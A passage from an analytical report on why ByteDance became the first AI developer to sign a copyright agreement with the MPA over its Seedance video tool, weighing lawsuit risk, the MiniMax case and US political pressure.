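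Like the MPA, Japan responded more quickly and formally to Seedance 2.0 than it had to Sora 2. But it had called on OpenAI to cease anything that could infringe copyright, whereas it planned to work with ByteDance and seek improvements. This is more consistent with Japan having learned from Sora what to expect than with it singling out a Chinese developer. If anything, Japan's own tensions with China gave it a reason to be harsher on ByteDance.

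### Why ByteDance signed an agreement first

ByteDance appears to be the first AI developer to sign an agreement with the MPA, although the MPA had attacked it more sharply than it had attacked OpenAI. *ByteDance and Hollywood reach copyright pact for AI video and image tools* (Chen, 2026) called the agreement a shift "from confrontation toward cooperation".

The two sides explained the agreement only in general terms. Knapp reported that Rivkin credited months of "constructive engagement". In a Chinese version of the announcement published by DoNews, John Rogovin of ByteDance said that responsible AI innovation was compatible with real protection for rightsholders, and that ByteDance valued its discussions with the MPA and its members. In these statements, neither man said why ByteDance had signed before any American developer, or whether the threat of a lawsuit played a part.

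One likely reason is that the MPA had written to ByteDance on behalf of all its members and set a deadline, which gave the two organizations a dispute to settle collectively. The MPA had sent OpenAI no such letter, and Disney had negotiated with OpenAI on its own. OpenAI then closed Sora, which left little for an agreement to cover. Midjourney and MiniMax were in court, and Google had dealt with Disney's most immediate complaint by blocking the characters.

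The MiniMax case also gave each side a reason to negotiate. The studios had learned that suing a company based abroad can be slow. Specialists told them that serving court papers in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. In December 2025 the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since filing. ByteDance would probably be easier to sue, since it does a lot of business in the United States and already faces the claims there over scraped YouTube videos.

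ByteDance could see that being Chinese might not protect it from a US lawsuit. On 22 May 2026, while ByteDance was in talks with the MPA, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the MiniMax case. He found that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). ByteDance's American ties also go well beyond the trademark application that had kept MiniMax in court.

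Political pressure probably made an agreement more valuable to ByteDance than it would have been to OpenAI. Two senators had demanded that ByteDance close Seedance, and an agreement let it show them public approval from the MPA, Hollywood's lobby group. If so, ByteDance's nationality made the attack on it harsher and gave it more reason to settle. ByteDance has not said this, and it had already opened Seedance to Americans about four months before it signed, so it evidently didn't think it needed the MPA's approval to enter the American market.

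It may have needed that approval more to win customers in the film industry. A studio would find it awkward to use a video generator while its trade association was demanding that the developer stop infringing.
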